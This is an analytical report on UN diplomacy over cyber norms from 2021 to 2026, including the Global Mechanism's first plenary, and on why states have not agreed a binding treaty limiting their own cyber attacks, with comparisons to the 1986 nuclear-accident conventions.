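Jürg Lauber of Switzerland chaired the first working group. The pandemic forced it to cancel its last session, planned for July 2020, and continue online. It adopted its report in New York on 12 March 2021.

Twenty governments had written the norms, but every UN member could now speak, propose changes and object, and none blocked the result. In the UN General Assembly's 2021 text, states recalled the eleven norms and called on one another to "avoid and refrain from" uses of technology inconsistent with the norms. They also named health care as infrastructure to protect, recommended that governments survey their own efforts to follow the norms, and suggested studying a global directory of contact points.

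The working group gave the response-team norm less attention. It repeated norm (f), on critical infrastructure, almost word for word and restated parts of norms (i) and (j), but it mentioned response teams only as something countries need to build and support.

Members could not agree on a treaty. They listed additional binding obligations among the ideas "not necessarily agreed by all States" and left the competing arguments to a summary that Lauber issued on his own responsibility.

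The expert group finished its report eleven weeks later, with guidance on each norm, including paragraphs on response teams. That December, Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, less than three months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The final report of 2025

The General Assembly had created the second working group at the end of 2020, again on Russia's initiative and before the first had finished. Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired it through eleven substantive sessions. Despite the war, the group agreed on annual progress reports in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and on a final report, A/80/257, on 11 July 2025.

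The UN General Assembly's text of the final report deals with the main disputed subjects as follows.

| Subject | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven norms | States "recalled and reaffirmed" that past groups had "recommended 11 voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible State behaviour" | Keeps the list and its voluntary status |
| Additional norms | "additional norms could continue to be developed over time"; proposals for them "are still being discussed" | Allows new norms but adds none |
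| Binding obligations | States noted "the possibility of future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate", and discussed a need to look for gaps in the law and to "further consider" such obligations | Keeps the subject open without starting negotiations |

The passages on additional norms and binding obligations both appear in lists of proposals, and the list on norms includes a warning that support for the items varied. The recommendations call only for states to continue discussing norms and law. Supporters of a treaty could say the subject was still on the agenda, while opponents could say they had conceded nothing.

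Some opponents thought they had conceded too much. According to Digital Watch, many delegations complained in the last weeks that references to humanitarian law had disappeared from the draft while minority proposals for new conventions had stayed. The final report quotes what the 2021 experts wrote about humanitarian law but does not go beyond it.

The working group's final report expands on norms (c), (f), (g), (h) and (i), but not on (k), the response-team norm. Under (h), the group suggested common templates for requesting help when critical infrastructure is under attack. Under (i), states proposed steps to keep the sale and use of commercial hacking tools consistent with international law. Elsewhere in the report, states encouraged response teams to cooperate more and proposed joint training and mentorship for teams in developing countries. These measures could make the teams more capable,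 but they do not restrain anyone from attacking them.

### Why the checklist is still a draft

In 2024 the working group annexed a "Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions" to its third progress report. Like ASEAN's regional checklist, it suggests steps governments can take to carry out each of the eleven norms. In the group's final report, states agreed only to keep discussing and updating the checklist at the Global Mechanism "with a view to its finalization".

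They gave no reason, but the July 2026 debate on norms suggests several. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Iran complaining that work on existing norms had moved ahead while nobody had set up a process for writing new ones. Iran wanted the two to proceed together. A government that wants new norms has a reason to hold back the checklist, because finishing it would give the other side what it wants and gain nothing in return.

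Israel, which opposes new norms, objected to the checklist's content. It wanted states to review the text more cautiously and redraft it where necessary. Kiribati supported the checklist but pointed out that telling a small state what to do does not give it the means to do it. Other supporters were in no hurry to finalize the text, and the European Union and South Korea both called it a "living document".

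Some governments may also worry about how others would use the checklist. The Netherlands hopes it will become the basis for voluntary self-reporting. A state could then face awkward questions about the boxes it left empty, even though the report says each state decides how to carry out the norms.

The delay has done little practical harm, because governments can already use the draft. Thailand said the ASEAN and UN checklists were guiding its national cyber security plan for 2028–2032. Formal adoption would show that all states accepted the suggested steps, but the steps would remain voluntary.

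### The directory of contact points

The second working group's most practical product is a global directory of contact points, which opened on 9 May 2024. Each participating government nominates officials whom other governments can reach about an incident. Diplomatic contacts usually work in a foreign ministry, and technical contacts often work in the national response team.

Suppose a worm is attacking hospitals in one country from infected machines in another. The victim's technical contact looks up the other country's entry and sends the machines' addresses, the times of the attacks and a request to clean or disconnect the machines. If nobody replies, or if the incident looks political, the victim's diplomatic contact can approach the other foreign ministry. The UN secretariat has written a sample message, but states kept its use optional so it would not slow urgent requests. They also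 agreed technical requests should be "factual and objective", which discourages officials from using the channel to make accusations.

Joining the directory does not oblige a government to help. The directory saves the victim from searching for the right office during an outbreak, which is valuable for countries whose response teams have few foreign contacts. Teams that already know each other will probably keep using their usual channels.

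More than a hundred states have joined. In its final report, the working group urged the rest to nominate contacts "as soon as possible" and suggested training and awareness campaigns to help them. Some governments have no national response team to nominate, and others have no staff to spare.

Every six months, the UN secretariat sends a "ping" to the contacts in the directory to check whether they respond. In March 2025, Gafoor ran simulation exercises over four days, with help from the UN's disarmament office, its disarmament research institute and the International Telecommunication Union. Participants practised using the directory and learned how the diplomatic and technical roles differ. The final report includes a request that the disarmament office hold such exercises regularly.

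These tests can reveal dead email addresses and confused officials, but not whether a government would answer a rival it suspects of spying or hand over evidence that implicated its own military. Russia pressed for improvements to the directory in July 2026, according to NAIIS, and proposed that the UN organise cyber exercises for developing countries.

### How the Global Mechanism works

UNODA explains that the General Assembly endorsed the plan for the Global Mechanism when it endorsed the final report in resolution 80/16. The forum is permanent, so states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years, as they did for the expert groups and working groups.

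The forum meets for two weeks a year. One week is a plenary session on threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. The other is for two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building. These groups meet informally, with some participants online, to hear from experts nominated by states, and they can send draft recommendations to the next plenary. A review conference every five years, starting in 2030, will decide which groups to keep, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

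Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block a new norm, the final checklist or a proposal to monitor compliance, as well as an attempt to weaken the existing norms. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* concludes that the old dispute over binding rules is unresolved and has moved "into a permanent venue".

The rule caused trouble from the start. At the organisational session in March 2026, Russia disputed how Egriselda López of El Salvador had become the nominee for chair, arguing that UNODA alone had guided the process, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Iran and Russia then asked for changes to the agenda. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the session closed without agreement on the agenda or on who would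 lead the thematic groups.

López settled both matters in time for the July plenary. States adopted the agenda without objection, and López confirmed Australia and Egypt to lead the group on security challenges and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on capacity. UNIDIR reports that Nicaragua, Venezuela and others still argued that the members should have chosen these leaders themselves.

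A company, university or campaign group that wants to take part applies for accreditation, which lasts for the rest of the five-year cycle. A government that objects must tell the chair but does not have to give a reason. The chair then spends up to three months trying to resolve the matter. After that, the forum can accredit the applicant only by consensus, so in practice any state can veto an applicant by maintaining its objection. States have agreed to use objections "judiciously".

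In July, Britain said it regretted that objections had kept out experts from the University of Exeter, who had helped write a handbook for governments preparing legal positions. Italy's statements that month included points from four organisations that Russia had blocked. On Russia's side, NAIIS, itself an accredited organisation, called López's wish to involve such groups in the thematic meetings "debatable".

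### The first plenary, July 2026

More than thirty delegations spoke in the debate on norms on 21 July, and most wanted states to carry out the existing eleven before writing more. Vanuatu summed up its position as "observance, not expansion". Tonga, speaking for fifteen members of the Pacific Islands Forum, also wanted the existing norms carried out first. It added on its own behalf that ransomware had encrypted its national health information system the year before, and that the norms already covered such an attack.

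China wanted new norms on artificial intelligence, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Under the infrastructure norm, as China described it, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or steal key data from it. Norm (f) does not cover theft and applies only to acts that already violate international law, so China's version would be considerably stricter, though still voluntary. Iran asked for norms on data security, the accountability of private companies and the use of technology in sanctions, and suggested that López compile all the proposals into a single draft.

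Brazil and Thailand were open to new norms alongside work on the old ones, though Brazil insisted on consensus. Cuba considered voluntary norms only an intermediate step and wanted a treaty with permanent monitoring.

Governments mentioned response teams mostly when describing their domestic work. Costa Rica wanted the forum to recognise the teams as trusted technical bodies, separate from offensive, intelligence and police work. Albania stressed the need to protect them. South Africa, Malawi and Switzerland were more interested in the norms on critical infrastructure. The United States, which had proposed the response-team norm, did not speak in this debate, and Russia spoke only to answer an accusation from Ukraine.

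The next day's debate turned to binding rules, according to another United Nations transcript. China called Russia's proposed convention "a very good basis for discussion". Iran treated it as a possible contribution, and Cuba and Venezuela also called for a binding instrument. South Korea and Israel thought existing law was enough. Ireland called demands for new rules premature, and France said only a few members treated such rules as a priority.

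Other governments fell between these positions. Brazil accepted that specific binding obligations might eventually be necessary. Malawi was willing to discuss them if states found real gaps in the law and broad agreement was possible. The Pacific states wanted help applying existing law first. Kiribati had sent three people, and the official who would draft its national legal position also had to cover everything else. A government in that situation can accept a consensus text fairly easily but would struggle to take part in years of treaty negotiations.

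Switzerland spoke for 33 states that wanted the forum to explain how existing law, including humanitarian law, applies. They called the 2025 report's lack of explicit language on humanitarian law "especially regrettable".

The thematic groups will meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Australian-Egyptian group will discuss emerging threats and how new technology affects critical infrastructure. The other will discuss the basic capacities that countries need to protect such infrastructure and carry out the agreed norms. Many delegations asked for realistic scenarios, such as ransomware in a hospital, in which diplomats, lawyers and technicians would work through the norms and the law together. A scenario in which the response team goes offline would test norm (k), but the chosen topics do not require one. Any draft recommendations would go to the 2027 plenary, which could adopt them only by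 consensus.

### What grew stronger

| Feature | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could negotiate | Experts from 20 states | All 193 UN members |
| Detail | A short paragraph for each norm | Guidance from the 2021 experts and a draft checklist |
| Forum | Temporary expert groups | A permanent body |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Monitoring | None | Voluntary self-reporting |
| Penalties | None | None |

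Wider membership is the most important gain, because a government can no longer dismiss the norms as the work of a small group. Cuba still tried in July, saying that norms from the old expert groups "do not enjoy universal acceptance". But Cuba could have blocked the 2021 and 2025 reports and did not. This does not prove that it supported them, since a government may also let a text pass because the text does it no harm.

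The norms probably spread so widely because they were voluntary. States that want a treaty could accept them as a first step, and states that oppose one could accept them as a substitute. A binding text would have forced the two camps to settle their differences, and either camp could have blocked it. The strongest specific rules that states in general have accepted are therefore still voluntary norms.

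By July 2026, more than 100 states had published views, alone or through a regional body, on how international law applies online. These views could count as evidence of customary law, though Brazil warned that silence about another state's position does not mean consent. States have developed the response-team norm in much less detail. The draft checklist suggests steps for carrying it out, but states have still not settled the questions about spying and private teams.

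The Global Mechanism's permanence helps mainly by keeping governments talking. If they fail to agree one year, it will meet again the next, whereas an expert group that failed left nothing behind. Permanence does not make agreement easier. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomed the new body but observed that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced efforts to write norms.

Monitoring of compliance with the norms has barely begun. Before the July plenary, the EU published an account of the laws and institutions it uses to carry out each norm, and Canada published a national survey. These reports give other countries useful examples, but a government is unlikely to report its own intelligence service's operations abroad. Vanuatu asked about the norms, "how do we know they are being met?" Portugal hoped that the forum would lead to "a formal system of mutual accountability",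 but states have not agreed on one.

Any punishment still comes from outside the forum. On 13 July, a week before the plenary, EU states and their allies jointly condemned cyberattacks by groups they say Russia controls. At the plenary, Ukraine accused Russia of attacking its energy and telephone networks, Russia accused Ukraine of sheltering hackers and fraudsters, and Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacks on essential civilian services. The Global Mechanism has no procedure for investigating such claims. After an exchange between Israel and Iran, López reminded delegations that time was short and asked them to keep to the agenda.

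## Why states did not write a treaty on their own conduct

Russia first proposed limits on states' use of information technology in 1998, and Western governments have opposed a treaty for most of the time since. Each side has a respectable legal argument but suspects that the other's argument hides its real motives.

### What Russia and its partners proposed

In September 2011 Russia promoted two texts dated ten days apart. One was an international code of conduct for information security, which Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent to the UN. The other was the concept for a convention. Tikk and Kerttunen describe them as parallel efforts towards a non-binding code and a new legal instrument.

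The United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011) contains the code of conduct. Adherence was "voluntary", so the code was not a treaty proposal. States that subscribed would have pledged not to use information technology for hostile activities and not to "proliferate information weapons". Russia had already used the term "information weapons" in 1998, but the sponsors did not define it. Even so, the pledge would have restrained states' own weapons more directly than any of the eleven norms of 2015.

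In the next clause, subscribing states would have pledged to help curb information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or undermines other countries' stability or "spiritual and cultural environment". Under that wording, Beijing could have asked London to act against a website supporting Tibetan independence.

Six states submitted a revised code in January 2015, after Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015). The revision dropped the pledge on information weapons, and in that respect restricted armed forces less than the original. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015), written for Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, compares the two versions. The 2011 code made online rights subject to national laws. The 2015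 code refers instead to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but it leaves out privacy and emphasizes the article that lets governments restrict expression.

The best argument for a treaty is that, unlike a voluntary norm, it would give the victim of another state's worm a legal claim. Small states also have reason to fear that powerful ones will interpret general principles such as non-intervention to suit themselves. Russia says its approach aims to keep conflicts from starting, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the SCO member states' initiative* (2015) contrasted the code with ideas for regulating cyber warfare. NAIIS argued in 2026 that binding obligations could also help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software.

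Critics suspect that Russia and its partners would cheat. Cyber operations are easy to hide and deny, so a government could sign a treaty and continue its operations while law-abiding rivals disarmed. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011) warned that negotiations might "trap the unwary who take the treaty seriously". Western governments' later accusation that Russia released NotPetya made such cheating easier to believe. But one can suspect bad faith behind any arms control proposal, and the usual way to test it is to offer a text that would require the other side to give something up.

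### Why Western governments refused

The United States was once less firmly opposed. In June 2010 Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, said that Russia's proposal was "perhaps, the starting point for international debate". Goldsmith's *Cybersecurity Treaties*, a sceptical essay from early 2011, quotes this remark and describes Washington as reconsidering its position.

By July 2025 that openness was gone. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), the American delegate told the UN working group that the United States "cannot accept any language" calling for new binding obligations, even in the mandate of its successor forum. IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* reports that Washington also opposed a separate thematic group on international law because it feared that others would use the group to promote a treaty.

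Western states oppose a new treaty partly because existing law already covers the worst attacks. While states negotiated one, attackers could claim that the rules were still being written. The United States and others rejected the 2011 code because it seemed to deny that existing law applied, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance*. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, thought that technical change could also make a treaty obsolete "before the ink has even had time to dry".

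Another reason Western governments strongly opposed any binding instrument, according to Tiirmaa-Klaar, was their fear that authoritarian states would use the code to legitimise control of online content and gain more power over how the internet is run. The code's wording justifies that fear. But a treaty against attacks on hospitals would not have to mention content, and Western governments could have proposed one but never did.

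This omission adds to the suspicion that countries with the best tools prefer vague rules. Some evidence for this comes from Goldsmith, who opposed a treaty. He discusses a proposal by two Americans, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, to ban attacks on civilian targets but allow spying and attacks on military ones. The proposal would have protected America's vulnerable private networks and preserved its military advantages. Goldsmith thought such ideas assumed that the United States was only a victim. In a 2010 survey by the security company McAfee, more technology experts at infrastructure companies worried about attacks from the United States than from any other country.

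### The treaties against criminals

States have written treaties on cybercrime, so a treaty about computers is possible. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001. It requires its parties to criminalise breaking into computers, damaging data, disrupting systems and distributing tools for doing so. Someone who releases a worm would probably commit several of these offences.

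The ILOVEYOU worm did not start the negotiations on the convention, although the convention opened for signature eighteen months after the worm spread in May 2000. The Council of Europe had decided in November 1996 to set up a drafting committee, and it released a draft in April 2000, shortly before the worm appeared. Prosecutors in the Philippines had to drop the ILOVEYOU case because the country had no suitable law, and this may have won the draft some support by showing how a gap in one country's law could shield an offender from everyone else's.

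Goldsmith considered the convention a failure because its definitions were vague, states could refuse to cooperate on broad grounds, and few had ratified it. His last point is now out of date, since 82 countries, including the Philippines, had joined by August 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. Russia helped prepare the convention but never signed it because it concluded that one article infringed its sovereignty. A former Council of Europe official says Russia misread the article.

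Russia then pushed for a global replacement treaty on cybercrime. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and the EU states against. The governments that had voted no still took part and helped narrow the text. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the UN Convention against Cybercrime mainly covers offences such as hacking and fraud. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024.

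The convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted three in early December 2026, along with 96 signatories. The United States has not signed. Russia's government plans to submit the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that states failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for meetings of the treaty's parties, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental groups.

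Russia also wants to add a protocol to the convention. A foreign ministry official said negotiations would begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to RAPSI's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Propp says the meeting will only consider whether to negotiate, and sees it as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

Neither convention stops a state from using worms itself. A government could jail a student for releasing a worm and let its military release another without breaking its promise to punish offenders. This probably made the conventions much easier for states to accept.

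### Binding agreements among partners

Some governments have also made binding promises about their own conduct, but only to countries they already worked with. In June 2009 the six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) signed the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*. In the preamble, they expressed concern about misuse of technology "both in the civilian and military fields". They also agreed not to carry out information attacks on one another's resources and critical systems.

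Russia and China signed a similar agreement in May 2015, less than two months before the UN experts adopted the eleven norms. Each promised not to carry out computer attacks on the other, and some newspapers called it a non-aggression pact. Neither agreement provides for inspections.

It is hard to tell whether the promises changed anything, because partners have little reason to wreck each other's power stations anyway. They do have reasons to spy on each other, and in 2022 the security company Check Point reported that hackers it linked to China had targeted Russian defence research institutes. If the Chinese government was responsible, it may have broken its promise, depending on whether the ban on computer attacks covers spying.

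| Agreement | Parties | Status, December 2026 | Limits on the parties' own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | 82 | In force | None |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agreement, 2009 | The organisation's members | In force | No information attacks on one another |
| Russia–China agreement, 2015 | 2 | In force | No computer attacks on each other |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | 3 ratifications | Not in force | None |

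No agreement in the table both binds rivals and limits what they may do to each other.

### Nobody can verify compliance

Arms control usually requires states to count one another's weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and watch factories, but malicious software is easy to copy and hide, and programmers can write it almost anywhere. Brown and Friedman remark that a base for advanced cyber warfare could look like "a college dormitory" from outside. Even if states could count cyber weapons, the count would not help much, because many of them work only against the system they were built for.

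Inspectors checking compliance would need access to a government's networks, and what they learned there would help their own side break in later. Borghard and Lonergan contrast this with the Cold War, when each superpower could photograph the other's missile sites from space without touching them. The nearest equivalent online is to hack into the other state's networks, and that state might think the intruder was preparing an attack.

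Cheating is also harder to catch in time than with older weapons. A state that secretly rebuilds banned missiles may need months or years, which gives its rivals a chance to notice and respond. Goldsmith points out that with cyber weapons, the first sign of cheating may be the attack itself.

States have signed treaties despite these difficulties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons and has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme, so sceptics can cite the same treaty as a warning. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation also made binding promises without inspections. *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* argues that other kinds of arms control show all the obstacles can be overcome.

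States could also ban certain uses of malicious software without banning the software. Helene Pleil and colleagues concluded from a literature review and expert interviews that traditional arms control does not suit cyber tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*. Pleil suggested defining and punishing particular uses instead. Victims would then only have to show who had attacked them, and nobody would have to search military networks for hidden worms.

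### Attribution is slow and disputed

A treaty between rivals lasts only if each state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Suppose a state would gain $G$ from an attack that breaks the treaty and lose $L$ if punished. If the victim identifies and punishes the attacker with probability $p$, the state gains on average by cheating whenever $G > pL$. At $p = 0.25$, the punishment has to be more than four times as large as the gain to deter the attack.

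Goldsmith imagines an adviser telling the president, "Sir, we are 38 percent sure the Chinese did it." Few presidents would retaliate on that basis. Even a government that is certain who attacked it may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing how its spies got it. Borghard and Lonergan add that the victim would have to persuade the treaty's other parties, many of which cannot investigate for themselves.

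But attribution has improved a great deal since Goldsmith wrote. In early 2011 he said that nobody knew for sure who was behind Stuxnet. Seven years later, groups of governments had publicly named the states they held responsible for WannaCry and NotPetya. If doubts about attribution had been the main obstacle to a treaty, Western resistance should have weakened as those doubts shrank, but it hardened.

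Better attribution of cyberattacks may have helped only one side. Russia rejects Western accusations as political, and most countries can't check them. Russia would not want a treaty that let the United States decide who had cheated. The United States might have liked such a treaty, but it did not ask for one.

### States want to keep their own tools

Cyber weapons let a government spy or do damage abroad at fairly low cost and without sending soldiers. They also lose much of their value once rivals know how they work, so governments cannot easily show each other what they would be giving up. Goldsmith wrote that "we aren't going to get restraint from our adversaries unless we restrain ourselves", but he thought the United States would not give up any of the National Security Agency's spying tools, and that nobody in Washington had publicly named any operations the country might end in return.

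America's rivals have similar reasons for avoiding a treaty. Goldsmith argued that China wanted to be able to threaten American infrastructure because its conventional forces were weaker, and that Iran and North Korea might want to keep the ability to shut down the American power grid. A ban on attacking civilian infrastructure would help the United States more than its rivals, because Americans depend more on vulnerable networks. A deal can fail even if it would make every country safer, because governments also care about how much their rivals gain.

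Rosenzweig (2013), in *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation*, endorsed the legal scholar Michael Glennon's prediction that states were unlikely to consent to new rules restricting cyber weapons. They have not done so since, except in agreements among partners. Something close to a test of their reasons came in 2017, when Microsoft proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would pledge not to attack companies or civilian infrastructure. The proposal came from an American company and had no clauses on extremism or spiritual values, yet no Western government took it up as a draft treaty. Concerns about censorship cannot explain their inaction, but a wish to keep their options open can.

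Voluntary norms suit governments that want to look responsible without giving up much. Mačák (2017) writes in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* that treaty proposals had met with "little enthusiasm" and that states were extremely reluctant to commit themselves on disputed legal questions. Instead, their representatives "seek refuge" in the vaguer language of norms.

Norms also have practical advantages over a treaty. They need no ratification, diplomats can revise them more easily as technology changes, and they can apply to companies, which cannot join a treaty between states. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) observes that states and others increasingly treat norms as "the regulatory tool of choice", but criticises advocates for focusing on what new norms should require and neglecting how norms come to shape behaviour. The practical advantages explain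 why states wrote norms, but not why they refused to write a treaty as well.

The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi on commercial cyber theft is the best counterexample, because China promised to give up something it had profited from. China-US Focus concluded that governments can agree to limit their behaviour even where formal arms control looks unpromising. But the promise was not legally binding, and it left both countries free to spy for national security.

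A wish to keep useful cyber weapons also does not explain why Russia, which has many, asks for a treaty. Russia may expect to cheat, or think that the United States would lose more from a treaty. Or it may care more about limiting foreign influence on its own population than about keeping its weapons.

### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

Western governments mostly use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data. Russia and China use "information security" to mean this and also protecting a society and its government from harmful content. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's 2009 agreement lists as threats the dominance of some countries in the "information space" and the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and their "spiritual, moral, and cultural environment".

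States find it hard to trade concessions when they disagree about what counts as an attack. The United States sees software that helps Chinese users get around censorship as serving free speech, while China may regard it as an attack. Goldsmith noted that if a treaty required states to stop attacks from their territory, China would want that duty to cover activists who distribute such software. An American government could not accept that without policing speech at home, and China would gain much less from a treaty that left it out.

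The difference persists. After the UN forum's July 2026 session, Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) gave the official Russian view that the greatest danger is the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and territorial integrity and to interfere in their internal affairs. That description might cover a foreign news site but would hardly cover a worm in a hospital.

Yet the UN Convention against Cybercrime shows that negotiators can work around the problem. Russia first proposed a much broader list of crimes but accepted a shorter one, partly because the treaty still gave it the global alternative to the Budapest Convention that it wanted. ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead* argues that even the rejected code of 2015 was useful because criticism of it clarified the main disagreements. Diplomats could in principle have left out content and drafted a treaty on attacks alone,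 but neither side has been willing to start there.

### Every state has a veto

The UN groups worked by consensus, so the American refusal in July 2025 was enough to stop the working group from recommending treaty negotiations.

Both working groups open to all 193 states reached consensus on final reports, while two of the six expert groups failed to, though none had more than 25 members. The number of states involved seems to have mattered less than how much the text required of them. IDSA gives middle powers and countries of the global South some of the credit for the second working group's success.

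Supporters of a treaty could also have avoided the veto by going through the General Assembly, which can open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the cybercrime convention over Western objections. After winning the vote on its working group in 2018, Russia could have asked the Assembly for a treaty conference on states' own conduct, but many governments that wanted to take part in a discussion might not have wanted a treaty. Tikk and Kerttunen wrote in 2018 that neither camp had won a critical mass of support.

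A majority of states cannot bind the states whose conduct matters most. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A cyber treaty without the United States, or without Russia and China, would leave most of the strongest attackers free to continue their attacks.

### Outbreaks ended before diplomats could act

Worm outbreaks usually peak within hours or days, while treaties take years to negotiate. Once engineers have contained a worm, politicians turn to other issues, and ministers have little reason to push for a treaty on a problem that seems to be over. After the 2017 expert group failed, Tikk and Kerttunen saw a "lack of real urgency" in how governments approached these tensions.

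Software updates were available for the flaws used by Code Red, Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry before the worms appeared. A researcher slowed WannaCry within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before encrypting files. NotPetya could still exploit the same Windows flaw six weeks later because many computers remained unprotected.

The belief that worms were a technical problem that had been solved probably spared governments some public pressure. It may have been true of the early worms. Individuals wrote most of them, and a treaty between states would not have stopped the student suspected of writing ILOVEYOU.

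Longer crises have not produced a treaty either. Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of cyberattacks for years, and engineers did not fix the problem quickly. Diplomats had plenty of time to act but still disagreed about what to do.

### Which causes mattered most

One way to rank the causes is to imagine removing each in turn and ask whether a treaty would have followed.

| Rank | Cause | Likely result without it |
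|---|---|---|
| 1 | States value their own tools | Rivals could accept a narrow ban on attacks at little cost, and a treaty becomes likely |
| 2 | "Information security" means different things | Serious talks could start, but each side would still protect its tools |
| 3 | Nobody can verify compliance | Cautious governments would lose their best reason to refuse |
| 4 | Attribution is slow and disputed | Breaches would be easier to punish, but few governments would be keener to sign |
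| 5 | Outbreaks ended quickly | Governments would face more pressure but still lack a text they could agree on |
| 6 | Every state has a veto | A majority could adopt a treaty that the main powers would not join |

States' reluctance to give up their own cyber tools ranks first among the explanations because it fits the widest range of evidence. States accepted treaties that punish private offenders and norms that barely restricted their own conduct. They made binding promises only to partners they had little wish to attack. Western governments did not take up even Microsoft's proposal, which had nothing to do with censorship.

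The disagreement over content ranks second among the reasons because it kept the two sides from bargaining. It also helps explain why members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, who shared a view of the threat, could reach a binding agreement. But the compromise on cybercrime suggests that governments can set the disagreement aside when they want a treaty enough.

Verification is harder to rank because it affects how much states value their tools. A government might give up a weapon if it could be sure that its rivals had done the same. Reliable inspection would therefore weaken the first cause, and someone could reasonably rank verification first. The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against that ranking, because states agreed to it without an inspection system. But Richard Nixon had already renounced America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because they seemed to have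 little military use. States appear to tolerate poor verification when they don't much want the weapon, and few governments think of cyber weapons that way.

The ranking of the top three explanations also depends on motives that governments seldom admit. Officials find it easier to say that a treaty could not be verified, or would encourage censorship, than that they want to keep their weapons. A Western proposal for a treaty banning only attacks on hospitals and power grids would help distinguish these explanations. If Russia and China rejected it because it lacked rules on content, the disagreement over information security should rank first.

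## Crises in other fields that did lead to binding agreements

Radioactive fallout and infectious diseases cross borders much as computer worms do, and states have reached binding agreements on both after a crisis. Most of the duties they accepted concern reporting, preparation and help, and few restrict the activity that caused the danger.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions of 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told no other country, and acknowledged the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. *The Chernobyl Accident*, in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, cites press reports that by 15 May nine people had died and 299 had gone to hospital with radiation sickness. Some of the 84,000 people living within 19 miles did not leave until a week after the explosion.

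Both sides in the Cold War quickly asked for new rules. In early May, G7 leaders called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an early warning system in a televised speech on 14 May. Cameron (1988) found that governments with nuclear power stations and governments that an accident might affect saw a common interest in safety.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. In *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes*, IAEA staff writer Joanne Liou credits the accident with their "swift adoption". But the negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985.

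The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report an accident "forthwith" to the IAEA and any country it may physically affect, including what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly pass on what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and any protective measures. Each party also keeps a contact point available at all times. The UN's cyber directory works similarly, but states have no legal duty to use it to report a worm.

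The duty to notify applies only if radiation has crossed a border, or may do so, and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention does not define that phrase, so the government with the most reason to play down an accident is the first to judge how serious it is. The Michigan Journal of International Law's *Chernobyl* recommended extending the convention to lesser incidents.

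The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes reactors on submarines, but its list of facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons. Reporting other accidents is optional, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons. A state can opt out of settling disputes through arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins. The convention does not limit how a state builds or runs a reactor.

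The assistance convention requires even less. According to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Much of the text removes practical obstacles to assistance. The requesting state directs the work on its territory, gives foreign helpers immunity from arrest and agrees not to sue them for damage they cause, although states can opt out of the last two duties. Norm (h), on helping a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, leaves governments about as much freedom, but a state that ignores a request under the convention violates international law.

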